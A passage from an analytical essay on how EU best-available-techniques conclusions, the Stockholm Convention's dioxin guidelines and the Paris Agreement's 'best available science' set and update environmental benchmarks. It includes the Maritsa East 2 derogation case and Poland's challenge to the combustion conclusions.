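Emissions figures can give competitors clues about a plant's output, fuel or costs. The Directive therefore limits full access to confidential or commercially sensitive information to the Commission and to public employees who represent member states or EU agencies and have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Everyone else in the process gets a version that does not identify the company or plant.

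If anonymous data would make an effective exchange impossible, representatives of environmental groups and industry associations may, as an exception, see the full information, provided they too have signed an agreement. Nobody may use it for any other purpose.

These rules make it harder to challenge a range. An environmental group that sees an anonymous plant at 14 milligrams cannot look up the age of its filter or ask the local inspector about it. The European Environmental Bureau complains that the Directive neither defines confidential business information nor explains who checks companies' confidentiality claims. The Bureau wants environmental performance excluded from such claims.

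Companies would probably reply that they fill in the questionnaires because they trust the recipients to protect their answers. The 2012 rules leave less room for secrecy than this suggests, since they describe naming example plants as very useful and unlikely to cause many problems.

### Industry's hold on the data and the weight of consensus

Operators own the plants, so a working group depends on them for much of its evidence. The European Environmental Bureau argues that companies have too many seats and environmental groups too few. It also objects to governments including operators in their national delegations, as it says Czechia, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain did in the ceramics review. In 2018, after Greenpeace criticised industry's role in the group on large power plants, the Commission demanded that public servants lead each delegation, but it did not ask governments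 to exclude operators.

The main defence of industry's role is that the people who know most about kilns usually work for kiln owners, and a group without them would have poorer data. The rules also make the Seville office responsible for verifying and analysing the information independently, and it can look for missing data itself. The 2024 confidentiality rules help a little too, because an operator in a national delegation is not a public employee and so has no right to see a rival's secrets on the government's behalf.

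But these safeguards apply mainly to data that somebody has submitted. If the cleanest brickworks in Europe never fills in a questionnaire, the lower end of the range may be too high and the group may not notice. Equipment suppliers could often point out the omission, though they may be reluctant to contradict their customers in front of them. The European Environmental Bureau therefore suggests letting suppliers speak in a closed meeting without the operators. This looks like one of its more practical ideas, because it would add the suppliers' technical knowledge while keeping that of the operators.

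It criticises consensus because the process can turn into counting the delegates around the table, which favours whoever sends the most. Formally this should matter little, since the working group does not need consensus and governments decide in the committee. Still, the Seville office has good reason to propose figures that most delegates can accept, because governments that disliked a figure in the working group can vote against it later.

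The organisation proposes defining consensus as agreement among governments, environmental groups, operators and suppliers. That would stop a large industry delegation from prevailing just because it has more members, but it could also give operators a veto they do not have now.

Industry does not always get its way either. In the *Joint Statement on Decarbonisation & Best Available Techniques Reference documents (BREFs)* (2024), published by FuelsEurope, several trade associations responded to the climate measures in the draft ceramics conclusions. FuelsEurope, which represents fuel producers, argued separately that EU laws on emissions trading, renewable energy and energy efficiency already cover the subject. But the working group could hardly have ignored the climate once the EU had written climate protection into the definition of "best".

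### New drafting rules and an innovation centre

The amended Directive required the Commission to revise the 2012 drafting rules by 1 July 2026. EU-BRITE (2026) reported that the committee of governments gave a favourable opinion on the new version on 13 July. The Commission had apparently not adopted it by early October. A Norwegian government note published by Europalov, *(Utkast) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning* (2026), still treated the text as a draft when last updated on 2 October, and the Seville office had announced no adoption.

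According to the note, the new rules would allow partial reviews, so a working group could revise the figures for one pollutant without reopening the whole document. They would also include the eight-year and four-year limits, strengthen the rules on confidential information and involve the EU's chemicals and environment agencies. The Directive may also change again. In June 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on a bill to simplify it (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

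The 2024 revision also created the Innovation Centre for Industrial Transformation and Emissions (INCITE) to follow emerging techniques and judge how mature they are and how well they perform. The Commission's impact assessment proposed using technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operation. If the centre placed a technique at level 8 or 9, that would be a sign that the BAT conclusions needed an update.

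Under the 2012 rules, the Commission was already supposed to consider new techniques when it decided what to review, but it relied largely on the previous document and on what forum members told it. INCITE now monitors new techniques as part of its regular work. BAT conclusions can now also include emission levels for emerging techniques, so a promising filter's performance may appear in an official document before the filter counts as BAT. That gives inventors some of the encouragement that Ackerman and Stewart found missing from BAT rules.

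INCITE cannot change a benchmark itself. If it identified a better kiln, a working group would still have to collect data and agree on a range, and the forum and the committee would have to consider the result. A partial review could shorten that work.

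## How an EU reference document becomes a limit in a permit

When the European Commission publishes new BAT conclusions for brickmaking, brickworks do not have to change anything immediately, because each operator must obey its permit, which still contains the old dust limit. The limit tightens only when the permit authority, usually a national or regional environment agency, revises the permit. The Directive's benchmark therefore updates with each new edition of the conclusions, but a permit stays based on an earlier edition until it is revised.

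### From a range to a number

Article 14(3) of the European Union's Directive makes the BAT conclusions the reference for setting permit conditions. In normal operation, a plant may not emit more than the BAT-AELs allow unless the authority grants a derogation, a reasoned exception. An EU government must apply BAT conclusions even if it voted against them, whereas an OSPAR government is not bound by a decision it voted against.

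Article 15(2) forbids authorities from prescribing a particular technique. If the range for dust is 2 to 8 milligrams per cubic metre, a brickworks permit might set a limit of 5, and the operator can reach 5 with any equipment it likes. This answers part of Ackerman and Stewart's complaint about BAT rules, because a firm that finds a cheaper way to reach 5 keeps the savings. The firm still gains nothing by cutting its emissions to 3.

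The limit applies at the point where the gas leaves the plant, and the authority must disregard any dilution before that point, so an operator cannot comply by blowing fresh air into the chimney. Operators report their monitoring results at least once a year. An authority may write the limit in a different form from the BAT-AEL, such as a monthly average instead of a daily one, but it must then check every year that emissions stayed within the BAT-AEL.

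Because instruments are imprecise, authorities usually allow operators some margin for measurement error. Since 2024 the Directive has capped this margin at the uncertainty of the measuring method. If the method is accurate to within 10%, the authority can treat a reading of 8.5 as 7.65, which complies with a limit of 8, but it can reduce a reading of 9 only to 8.1, which does not comply. The Commission had until 1 September 2026 to adopt a common method for assessing compliance.

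Governments can also set limits once for a whole class of plants, through what the Directive calls general binding rules, and let each permit refer to them. Small authorities then don't have to argue with every operator. The risk is that a single limit for many plants will be set at a level the least capable plant can meet. The 2024 text therefore requires governments to group plants with similar characteristics and to set the strictest limit that each group can achieve.

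Carbon dioxide mostly falls outside this system. If the EU's emissions trading scheme covers a plant's emissions of a greenhouse gas, the plant's permit must not limit direct emissions of that gas unless a limit is necessary to prevent significant local pollution. Adding climate protection to the definition of "best" therefore affects permits less than the wording suggests.

### Which end of the range

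Until 2024, Article 15(3) required only that emissions should not exceed the BAT-AELs. A limit of 8 satisfied that rule, even for a brickworks that could easily manage 3. An authority had good reasons to choose 8, because that limit required no study of the individual kiln, gave the operator little cause to appeal, and was less likely to be breached when emissions rose temporarily. If it did choose 8, the lower part of the range, which the working group had spent years negotiating, had no effect on the permit.

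The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment examined a measure that would have made the lower end of the range the starting point for permit limits, which suggests that authorities were not already starting there.

The amended Article 15(3) requires the authority to set the "strictest achievable" limit, considering the whole range. The operator first has to assess whether it can meet the strictest end of the range and show the best overall performance its installation can reach with BAT. The operator may take into account side effects on other parts of the environment, such as extra waste or electricity use. If the brickworks shows that it cannot get below 4 with its clay, the limit should be about 4.

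Under the old text, an authority that wanted a limit of 4 had to explain why it was asking for more than the minimum. Now the operator has to explain why it cannot reach 2. But the operator also writes the assessment, and an agency without a kiln specialist may miss its flaws. The legislators could have countered this by presuming that every plant can reach the lower end, but that would have been hard on plants unlike the one that set the lower figure. The word "achievable" protects those plants.

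The new wording reaches operators through national law, because a directive requires governments to write its requirements into their own legislation. Governments had until 1 July 2026 to do this for the 2024 changes. The member states have agreed their position on the simplification bill, which is part of the Commission's "environmental omnibus", a package that covers several environmental laws. The bill also needs the European Parliament's agreement, and the 2024 text stands until the bill becomes law.

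### A derogation in practice: Maritsa East 2

Maritsa East 2 is a state-owned power station in south-eastern Bulgaria. Its eight generating units burn local lignite, a soft brown coal that emits a lot of sulphur dioxide, and each unit has equipment that removes most of the gas before it reaches the chimney. In December 2018 the Bulgarian environment agency updated the plant's permit to reflect the EU's 2017 conclusions for large combustion plants. Those conclusions normally allowed at most 320 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre, according to MRF (2023), a Danish case commentary that reprints the later EU judgment.

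Instead of writing 320 into the permit, the agency required the plant to remove 97% of the sulphur from some units and 97.5% from others, which could mean emissions of up to 570 milligrams. These percentages are close to the 98.32% the plant needed to meet the BAT level, but air pollution depends on the small share that escapes. The published figures are consistent if the untreated gas contains about 19,000 milligrams per cubic metre, which would give the following emissions.

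| Sulphur removed | Where the figure comes from | Sulphur dioxide left (mg per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Permit, some units | 570 |
| 97.5% | Permit, other units | 475 |
| 98% | Local air quality plan | 380 |
| 98.32% | Needed to meet the BAT level | 320 |

The agency's reason was cost. According to *Air Pollution as a Whole* (Bruno, 2024), a case note on the dispute, reaching 98.32% would have cost €156 million, against €20 million for 97%. The extra €136 million would have cut the remaining emissions by 44%. The Directive allows a derogation only where the plant's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the BAT-AELs disproportionately high compared with the environmental benefits.

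The operator's finances are not among these grounds, which is sensible because finances can change faster than a permit. SeeNews' *Bulgaria should not have granted TPP derogation from air pollution norms* (2023) reports that Maritsa East 2 made a profit of about €390 million in the first eleven months of 2022, after a loss in the same months of 2021.

The environmental group For the Earth challenged the permit. A regional court dismissed the case in August 2020. The court accepted that the cost was excessive and declined to consider the air quality plan of the nearby municipality of Galabovo, which called for at least 98% removal. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU Court of Justice how the Directive's derogations fit with EU air quality limits. The area had exceeded the sulphur dioxide limits since 2007.

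In March 2023 the judges held that an authority must refuse a derogation that could contribute to a breach of the air quality limits or undermine the measures in an air quality plan. They read the Directive's ban on derogations that cause "significant pollution" as covering any such breach, and held that uncertainty about the effects counts against the derogation. The authority must also add up the pollution from all sources in the area, so a power station's operator cannot defend a derogation by pointing to other plants or household stoves.

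The judgment relied partly on Article 18 of the Directive, under which a permit must include additional measures if an environmental quality standard requires more than BAT can achieve. This rule is easier to apply than the similar one in OSPAR's Appendix 1, because Article 18 refers to standards in EU law, and for sulphur dioxide a monitoring station can show whether the air meets them.

Some lawyers doubt that the Directive needs derogations for cost. Bruno points out that the definition of BAT already takes economic considerations into account, so the derogation adds a second layer of exceptions. But the definition applies to the industry as a whole and does not account for an individual plant's unusual fuel or awkward site.

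A plant can also be at a disadvantage if it was designed before the conclusions came out. Lynemouth Power, which runs a converted power station in north-east England, finished designing the conversion in 2015 to meet the emission limits in the Directive's annexes. The combustion conclusions came out two years later with different figures. The British regulator granted the station time-limited derogations for nitrogen oxides and dust.

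Greenpeace Bulgaria complained that the derogation for Maritsa East 2 had no end date, according to BTA's *Supreme Administrative Court Revokes Emissions Derogation for Maritsa East 2 Power Plant*. The case went back to the regional court, which this time annulled the permit update. The Supreme Administrative Court confirmed the annulment on 18 May 2026 (Fakti, *Greenpeace*, 2026). It found that the agency had not assessed the cumulative pollution and had contradicted the municipal plan.

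By then, more than seven years had passed since the agency granted the derogation, nearly a full review cycle for a reference document. The operator said that it was still generating electricity and that the ruling returned the file to the environment agency, according to Fakti's *"TEC Maritsa East 2" EAD continues to operate in compliance* (2026), which is based on the company's press release.

The 2024 amendments moved the derogation rules to Article 15(5) and tightened them. The operator must assess how the higher emissions will affect pollutant concentrations in the surroundings, and the authority may not grant a derogation that could put quality standards at risk. The authority must record its reasons in an annex to the permit and reassess the derogation every four years, or sooner if it reopens the permit. The old text required reassessment only when the authority reopened the permit.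 Under the new rule, a derogation from December 2018 would have been due for reassessment by the end of 2022.

A derogation under Article 15(5) also cannot exceed the emission limits that the Directive's annexes set for some kinds of plant, including combustion plants. A separate exception covers crises such as a severe energy shortage, for three months at a time and six at most. If the Commission objects to a crisis derogation, the government must revise it.

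### Poland's challenge to the combustion conclusions

Because BAT conclusions are a legal decision, a government can challenge them in court, as Poland did with the 2017 combustion conclusions, which also applied to Maritsa East 2. Those conclusions cover plants with a thermal capacity of at least 50 megawatts. Such plants produce a third of the EU's polluting emissions, according to Agence Europe's *Emissions from large combustion plants, Commission has adopted a new decision* (2022).

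Poland's technical objections concerned the emission levels produced by the Seville process. According to *BAT conclusions for large combustion plants annulled*, a summary by the law firm CMS, Poland claimed that the BAT-AELs for nitrogen oxides, mercury and hydrogen chloride rested on incorrect and unrepresentative data. Poland also objected to some of the levels for plants that run fewer than 1,500 hours a year, and argued that the contested levels were disproportionate. Bulgaria and Hungary supported Poland, while Belgium, France and Sweden supported the Commission.

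The EU General Court decided *Poland v Commission* (2021) on the voting rules instead. The EU had been moving from the Treaty of Nice system, which gave each government a fixed number of votes, to the Treaty of Lisbon system, which counts states and population. For a transitional period, a government could ask for a vote under the older rules. Poland asked within that period, but the committee voted shortly after it ended and used the newer rules. The court held that the committee should have used the older rules and annulled the whole decision. The court did not rule on the mercury data or Poland's other technical complaints.

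Annulling the decision could have left permit authorities without a reference for the EU's largest power stations, but the court kept it in effect until a new one replaced it, for up to twelve months. The four-year period for updating permits under the 2017 conclusions ended in August 2021, while the annulled decision was still in effect, so plants had to meet its limits.

The European Commission's replacement, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/2326* (2021), dates from 30 November 2021. Its technical annex has the same content as the old one, so Poland's power stations faced the same numbers as before. The Commission had also appealed, and according to MRF the Court of Justice upheld the annulment Poland had won.

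The judges had no need to examine the plant measurements once they had found a fault in the vote, so their ruling is not an endorsement of the data. A court would probably hesitate to overrule a working group on technical questions that the group had spent years on. A government that thinks a range is too strict therefore has its best chance of changing it in the working group in Seville.

### How long a better technique can wait

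If a better dust filter is shown to work in the week after the Commission publishes the brickmaking conclusions, the Directive's deadlines determine how long it may take before every brickworks has to match its performance. That time depends on whether one counts the eight-year review cycle from one edition to the next or from one edition to the start of the next review.

| Step | What the Directive allows | Years, counting from edition to edition | Years, counting to the start of the next review |
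|---|---|---|---|
| Review cycle | 8 years, as an aim | 8 | 8 |
| Exchange of information | 4 years at most | within the cycle | 4 |
| Forum's opinion | 6 months after the final meeting | within the cycle | 0.5 |
| Vote and publication | no fixed limit | within the cycle | not limited |
| Updating permits and complying | 4 years | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **12** | **16.5, plus the vote** |

"Cycle" more naturally means the time from one edition to the next, so twelve years is the fairer figure. But the Directive doesn't stop a review from starting late, as the one for iron and steel did in March 2026. If that review and the forum take the full time allowed, new conclusions will appear in late 2030 at the earliest, and steelworks will have until late 2034 to comply. A technique proven just after the 2012 conclusions came out could then take more than 22 years to become a general requirement.

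By the end of the last four years, the authority must have updated the permit and the plant must comply with it, so an authority that spends three years on the permit leaves the operator one year to install the equipment. Only conclusions for a site's main activity start this four-year period. When new combustion conclusions come out, the authority does not have to update the permit of a paper mill that has its own large boiler. It takes the conclusions into account the next time it reconsiders the permit, which may not happen until new paper conclusions come out.

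An authority that wants to move faster may set stricter conditions under Article 14(4) than the BAT in the conclusions can achieve. Article 14(5) also lets it base a permit on a technique the conclusions do not mention, after judging it against the criteria in the Directive's Annex III. The authority could therefore require the brickworks to match the new filter the following year. Both powers are optional, and an authority that uses them has to defend its own technical judgment instead of relying on the Commission's.

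Article 19 requires governments to ensure that authorities follow, or are told about, developments in BAT and pass the information on to the public concerned. This makes it harder for authorities to claim they did not know about a development, and a neighbour of the brickworks could use the information to press for a stricter limit. The Directive also requires authorities to reconsider a permit early in certain cases, for instance if the pollution is serious enough to need new limits, if operational safety requires other techniques, or if a new quality standard makes it necessary.

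Plants that no BAT conclusions cover are subject to a rule that is stricter in one respect. Under Article 21(4), the authority must reconsider their permits, and update them if necessary, whenever developments in BAT allow a significant reduction in emissions. A new filter can therefore trigger an update for these plants, while a brickworks that the conclusions cover can usually wait for the next edition.

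## The Stockholm Convention's guidelines, which parties must consider but need not follow

The Stockholm Convention's guidelines are not binding. When they change, a party has no deadline to respond and may leave its rules as they are after reading the new edition. An EU permit authority, by contrast, has four years to bring permits into line with new BAT conclusions. The Convention took effect in May 2004 and has 186 parties, so its guidelines cover far more countries than the EU's documents do.

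### Which plants must use the best techniques

Most of the Convention bans or restricts chemicals that people make on purpose, such as certain pesticides. Article 5 covers chemicals that form by accident, mainly when organic material and chlorine burn incompletely, and dioxins are the best known of these. Annex C lists the chemicals and the industries that release them. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), an unofficial text with amendments up to 2017, has six entries in its list of chemicals, one of which covers dioxins and the closely related furans.

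Each party must reduce its total releases of these chemicals, with the goal of "continuing minimization and, where feasible, ultimate elimination". The treaty text on InforMEA, the United Nations portal for environmental agreements, defines best available techniques in nearly the same words as the EU's Directive. Both definitions take costs into account at the scale of the industry.

Annex C adds that BAT should take into account the plant's technical characteristics, its location and local environmental conditions. In the EU, these are grounds for a derogation, which an authority has to justify in writing. Under the Stockholm Convention, they help determine what counts as BAT, so a government can ask less of a remote plant without granting it an exception.

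What a government must do about a plant depends on the industry and on when construction began.

| Type of source | Examples | What the party must do |
|---|---|---|
| New plants in the Part II industries | Waste incinerators, cement kilns burning hazardous waste, pulp mills bleaching with chlorine, some metal works | Require BAT, no later than four years after the treaty takes effect for that party, and promote BEP |
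| New sources in other industries | Crematoria, industrial boilers, waste oil refineries | Require BAT if the party's own action plan singles out the industry; otherwise promote BAT and BEP |
| Existing sources of either kind | An incinerator that was already running | Promote BAT and BEP |

A source is new if its construction or substantial modification began at least a year after the treaty took effect for the country. For the first parties, an incinerator begun in early 2005 is therefore an existing source. Their governments had to require BAT for new incinerators by May 2008, but they need only promote it for the existing one until the operator substantially modifies it. Article 5 does not define "promote", and a training course for plant managers might be enough.

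### "Should take into consideration"

Parties applying BAT and BEP "should take into consideration" the general guidance in Annex C and the guidelines adopted by the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of all member governments. Under the EU's Directive, by contrast, BAT conclusions "shall be the reference" for permit conditions.

In treaties, "shall" normally creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation, and the Stockholm Convention uses both. Under Article 3, parties that already assess pesticides and industrial chemicals "shall, where appropriate, take into consideration" a set of scientific criteria. The sentence on BAT uses "should", so read strictly, it does not oblige a government to consult the guidelines before it licenses an incinerator.

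Two texts give some support to a firmer reading. Another part of Article 5 says parties "shall" promote substitute materials and processes, "taking into consideration" the same guidelines, so considering them is part of that duty. The Conference has also passed a decision, published on InforMEA, that "reminds" parties to take the guidelines into consideration, and people are normally reminded of things they are already supposed to do. Still, InforMEA tags the decision as "soft law", and Article 5 does not require a government that departs from the guidelines to explain why.

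Article 5 names no edition of the guidelines, so its reference to them is dynamic. If the guidelines were binding, Dorf's concern about lawmaking power that a state cannot take back would be serious, because the Convention allows no reservations and a country cannot join while opting out of Article 5.

### A new incinerator, and a country without one

Suppose a city plans an incinerator for 200,000 tonnes of household waste a year. The waste contains chlorine, for instance in salt and some plastics, so dioxins can form in the furnace if the waste burns incompletely. They can also form afterwards on dust particles as the exhaust gas cools.

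Under Annex C, the government should first consider alternatives to building the plant, such as recycling, separating waste and producing less of it. If the city goes ahead, the annex suggests measures for the government to consider when it decides what counts as BAT. The operator can improve combustion by keeping the gas hot enough for long enough, typically at least 850°C for two seconds. It can clean the gas by oxidation, by removing dust, or by adsorption, in which dioxins stick to a material such as activated carbon. It can also treat the ash and wastewater, because a good filter moves much of the dioxin from the gas into the residue.

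The 2007 edition of the guidelines' chapter on incinerators associated BAT with dioxin emissions of no more than 0.1 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per cubic metre of gas, with each dioxin weighted by its toxicity relative to a reference compound. A government may write this number into an incinerator's permit, since Article 5 lets parties meet their BAT commitments through release limits, or it may choose a different number. The EU's binding ranges, set in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/2010* (2019), have upper ends of 0.04 to 0.08 nanograms, depending partly on how the plant samples its gas, according to the Source Testing Association (2021).

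IPEN (2022), a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, argues that the guidance on destroying contaminated waste concentrates on incinerators and cement kilns and needs more on methods that do not burn the waste. This complaint is reasonable, since the treaty's own annex puts preventing dioxins first, but a country can only use the other methods if somebody sells them at the scale it needs.

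The four-year rule does not affect a country that has no incinerators and plans none. Within two years of joining, such a country must still draw up an action plan that estimates its present and future releases, assesses its laws, sets out strategies with a schedule, and provides for a review every five years. It must also report to the Conference. Its largest source may well be rubbish burning on open dumps. Annex C lists open burning in Part III, among the sources for which BAT is not automatically compulsory, so the government only has to promote better practice unless its action plan goes further.

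A government that lacks money must still follow the rule on new incinerators, but the treaty requires developed countries to provide funds so that poorer parties can meet the "agreed full incremental costs" of their obligations. If a basic incinerator costs €60 million and one with proper gas cleaning costs €75 million, the incremental cost is €15 million. In Article 13, the parties also acknowledge that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries keep theirs on finance and technology. Due diligence also allows for limited means, but the Convention's allowance is written into the treaty text, which also indicates who should make up the shortfall.

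### How the experts revise the guidelines

The Conference set the current procedure in 2017, in decision SC-8/6 (available on InforMEA). Parties and others nominate experts to an open roster. The Secretariat invites 25 to 30 of them to each meeting, considering their expertise, region and gender, and may add up to five specialists. The experts meet at least once every two years, and small teams write drafts between meetings. Experts, governments and others can then comment on the drafts.

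The work is tied to the Conference's meetings, normally held every two years. For the cycle that began in 2017, the Secretariat asked for information in May, the experts agreed on proposals in the autumn, the teams wrote drafts by the following June, and final versions were due in January 2019. The Seville office needs longer than that just to collect data and write a first draft. The Stockholm experts save time by using other people's work, and their instructions include collecting recently updated BAT reference documents.

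Decision SC-8/6 calls the guidelines a "living document" but says they "do not require major revision". It directs the experts mainly to updates needed when the Conference adds chemicals to the treaty. The experts are also supposed to evaluate improved technologies, but a better incinerator filter does not trigger a revision the way a newly listed chemical does.

In 2019 the Conference made ten chapters priorities, including the one on incinerators, in a decision also available on InforMEA. Under the timetable, drafts were due by January 2021. Five of the ten chapters are dated 2021, three 2023 and two 2025. These dates come from the Convention's official list, *Unintentional POPs guidance documents* ("POPs" are persistent organic pollutants), which gives a date for each of the 17 chapters on particular sources.

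| Year of current version | Chapters |
|---|---|
| 2007 | Crematoria; motor vehicles, especially those using leaded petrol; destruction of animal carcasses |
| 2021 | Waste incinerators; cement kilns burning hazardous waste; two chapters on metal works; open burning of waste; fossil fuel boilers; wood and biomass burners; waste oil refineries |
| 2023 | Home heating and cooking; textile and leather dyeing; vehicle shredders; smouldering of copper cables |
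| 2025 | Pulp bleached with chlorine; certain chemical production |

Some of the chapters that date from 2007 are more out of date than others. The vehicles chapter matters less each year because countries have phased out leaded petrol for cars. Crematoria are still widely used, and since 2007 OSPAR's members have come to regard equipment that removes mercury from crematorium exhaust as normal. Some of that equipment also catches dioxins, so the crematoria chapter is probably missing useful experience.

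Even so, the voluntary guidelines are on average more current than the EU's binding documents. Only three of the 17 chapters are more than eight years old, compared with 25 of the EU's 34 documents. One likely reason is that revising a chapter doesn't automatically change anyone's permit, so companies and governments have less reason to fight over each figure. This may also explain why drafts receive few comments. The Stockholm Convention's *Unintentional POPs releases* page lists five sets of comments on the 2024 draft about pulp and six on the draft about chemical production. Guinea, Myanmar and Oman commented on both, apparently each submitting the same document twice.

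The 2025 Conference agreed to list three more chemicals, including the pesticide chlorpyrifos, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records. In decision SC-12/5 it asked the experts to continue their work under a new workplan, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Review and update of the guidelines and guidance on best available techniques*. At their November 2025 meeting in Geneva, the experts decided to extend the guidance on some industrial chemicals to cover related substances and to revise the guidance on UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. They postponed until June 2026 the decision on whether chlorpyrifos needed guidance. All the updates named in the Stockholm Convention's *Expert meeting on Best Available Techniques and Best Environmental Practices* concern chemicals that people make deliberately, not incinerators or the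 other sources in Annex C.

Some of the work has taken much longer than the two-year cycle. The guidance on cleaning up contaminated sites took nine years, according to IPEN, whose advisers helped draft it.

### Whether voluntary guidelines change anything

One argument for voluntary guidelines is that a binding dioxin limit would have had to suit members as different as Germany and Guinea. Negotiators might have chosen a limit the poorest members could meet, which would have required nothing of the richest, or chosen a stricter one and lost members. Voluntary guidelines let the experts describe a good plant without considering who can afford it. A government building its first incinerator must require BAT but may have no specialist of its own, so a free and fairly recent chapter of the guidelines could save it years of work.

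The argument against the guidelines is that they may have the most influence in the places that need them least. EU members already have to apply stricter ranges to their incinerators. For old plants and open dumps, a party need only promote improvements, and a new edition of the guidelines does not add to that duty.

Release inventories should help settle the matter, and the 2019 decision encourages parties to update theirs for dioxins and furans every five years. Most countries cannot measure every chimney, so they estimate releases using the Convention's Toolkit, a manual that gives emission factors for different types of plant. A country multiplies the tonnes burned by the factor for that type. If the factor were 30 micrograms of dioxin per tonne for an old incinerator and 0.5 for a modern one, the estimate for the port city's 200,000 tonnes would be 6 grams a year from an old plant and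 0.1 grams from a modern one.

The 98% fall depends on the assumption that the modern plant performs as designed. If the operator stopped buying activated carbon, the estimate would stay at 0.1 grams until somebody noticed and reclassified the plant. An inventory of this kind can show that a country has bought better equipment, but it is weaker evidence that less dioxin is reaching the air. It also cannot separate the influence of the guidelines from that of national law or a donor's conditions.

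Article 16 requires the Conference to evaluate periodically, starting in 2008, whether the Convention as a whole is working, using environmental monitoring, national reports and information about non-compliance. The 2017 evaluation, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, identified reducing accidental releases as a priority for further action. Information about non-compliance was not available then, because governments did not agree until 2023 on the compliance procedures that Article 17 required "as soon as practicable".

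A compliance committee can ask whether a country has an action plan and whether its law requires BAT for new incinerators. It would have more trouble judging a government that had set a dioxin limit five times higher than the guidelines suggest. That government might have studied the chapter and decided that its conditions justified a weaker limit, or it might never have read it. Article 5 does not require reasons, so the government need not say which in its national report.

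## Best available science in the Paris Agreement

The Stockholm Convention has a chapter on incinerators that a government can consult when planning one, but the Paris Agreement has no chapters on power stations or cement works. Its benchmark is "best available science", which is mostly knowledge about the climate as a whole. Governments can learn from it how fast global emissions have to fall, but not how much of the reduction each of them is responsible for.

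### Where the phrase appears

In Article 4.1 of the *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parties "aim to" bring global emissions to a peak as soon as possible and to make rapid cuts afterwards "in accordance with best available science". The aim is collective, and developing countries are expected to peak later, so a government does not breach the article merely because its own emissions are still rising.

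Article 7.5 concerns adaptation, or adjusting to the effects of climate change, for example by building flood defences. The parties acknowledge that adaptation "should be based on and guided by the best available science" and, as appropriate, by traditional, indigenous and local knowledge. Planners can therefore consider what villagers know about where a river floods alongside the results of a climate model.

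Article 14.1, the subject of Peeters' *The Global Stocktake* (2021), requires the parties' joint conference, not individual governments, to review the parties' collective progress periodically "in the light of equity and the best available science".

None of these clauses names the IPCC, although Article 13 does. It requires each country to compile its emissions inventory with methods that the IPCC has accepted and the parties have agreed on. Governments thus specified a source for accounting methods, subject to their own approval, but left open which source of science should guide the size of emissions cuts.

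### A total without shares

An inspector can compare a single brickworks with the EU's BAT conclusions because they describe what a well-run plant achieves. The main findings of climate science on emission cuts, by contrast, concern global totals. When the parties to the Paris Agreement completed their first global stocktake in December 2023, they recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require global greenhouse gas emissions to fall by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019, and carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero by 2050. These figures came from the IPCC.

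If the world consisted of two countries, one rich and one poor, each emitting 100 million tonnes, they could emit 114 million tonnes between them and still meet the 2030 figure. Each could cut to 57 million. If the poor country had twice as many people and both agreed that everyone should have the same allowance, the rich country would cut to 38 million and the poor one to 76 million. The science rules out cuts to 90 and 80 million, because the total would be too high, but it gives no reason to prefer either of the divisions that add up to 114 million. It also does not determine whether a government should build wind farms or insulate houses.

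Cost limits what counts as BAT, since a filter that an industry cannot afford does not qualify, but it does not change the 43% figure. In this respect the clause resembles the strictest German formula, from the Kalkar case, except that no authority issues countries permits to emit.

The two kinds of benchmark also move for different reasons. A brickworks that delays buying a filter will face the same range next year unless someone revises it. When governments delay cutting emissions, they use up more of the carbon budget (the total carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level), so meeting the same goal requires steeper cuts. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026), the parties acknowledged at their November 2025 summit in Belém, Brazil, that past emissions had used at least four-fifths of the budget for an even chance of staying within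 1.5°C.

### Pledges every five years

Each government writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and must submit a new one every five years. Under Article 4.3, each pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", but no committee can reject a pledge as too weak.

The global stocktake also takes place every five years, halfway between rounds of pledges. The first was in 2023 and the second is due in 2028. Governments' next pledges then have to be "informed by" its outcome.

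IPCC reports enter the cycle through the stocktake. The panel published its Sixth Assessment Report in stages between 2021 and March 2023. The parties used it in their review, included some of its figures in the outcome they adopted that December, and were due to submit new pledges in 2025. An IPCC finding therefore reaches a national pledge only after governments have jointly decided what to take from it. Each government then decides for itself what being "informed" requires, which gives it far more discretion than an EU permit writer has.

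By the Belém summit, 122 parties had submitted new pledges. The parties estimated that fully implementing the latest pledges would lead to warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the Agreement. They acknowledged that this was not enough. Cheaper technology and national politics also affected emissions over that decade, so not all of the improvement is due to the stocktake.

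### Who writes the science

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments are members. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published studies in three working groups, and the IPCC does no original research. According to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse*, one group covers the physical science, another covers climate impacts and adaptation, and the third covers ways of cutting emissions. A synthesis report combines their findings.

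Experts and governments review drafts of IPCC reports, and the authors state most findings either as facts or with a level of confidence. Government representatives go through each report's Summary for Policymakers line by line. This weakens the objection that the people who edit a benchmark are not accountable to those bound by it, but it also gives governments some influence over how strict the benchmark looks.

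Each IPCC report covers only studies published before a cut-off date. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, said in 2024 that studies that miss the cut-off can be considered in a later assessment (Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*). Because the panel takes five to seven years over an assessment, some important findings go unassessed for a long time.

### One million tonnes of methane

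IPCC figures bind individual countries more directly in emissions accounting. A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide but stays in the air for a shorter time. To add the gases together, governments use a conversion factor called the global warming potential, which compares the warming effect of one tonne of each gas over 100 years. The IPCC recalculates the factors as knowledge improves, and has done so four times since 1996, according to *What is a Global Warming Potential?*, an explainer from the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains emissions accountants.

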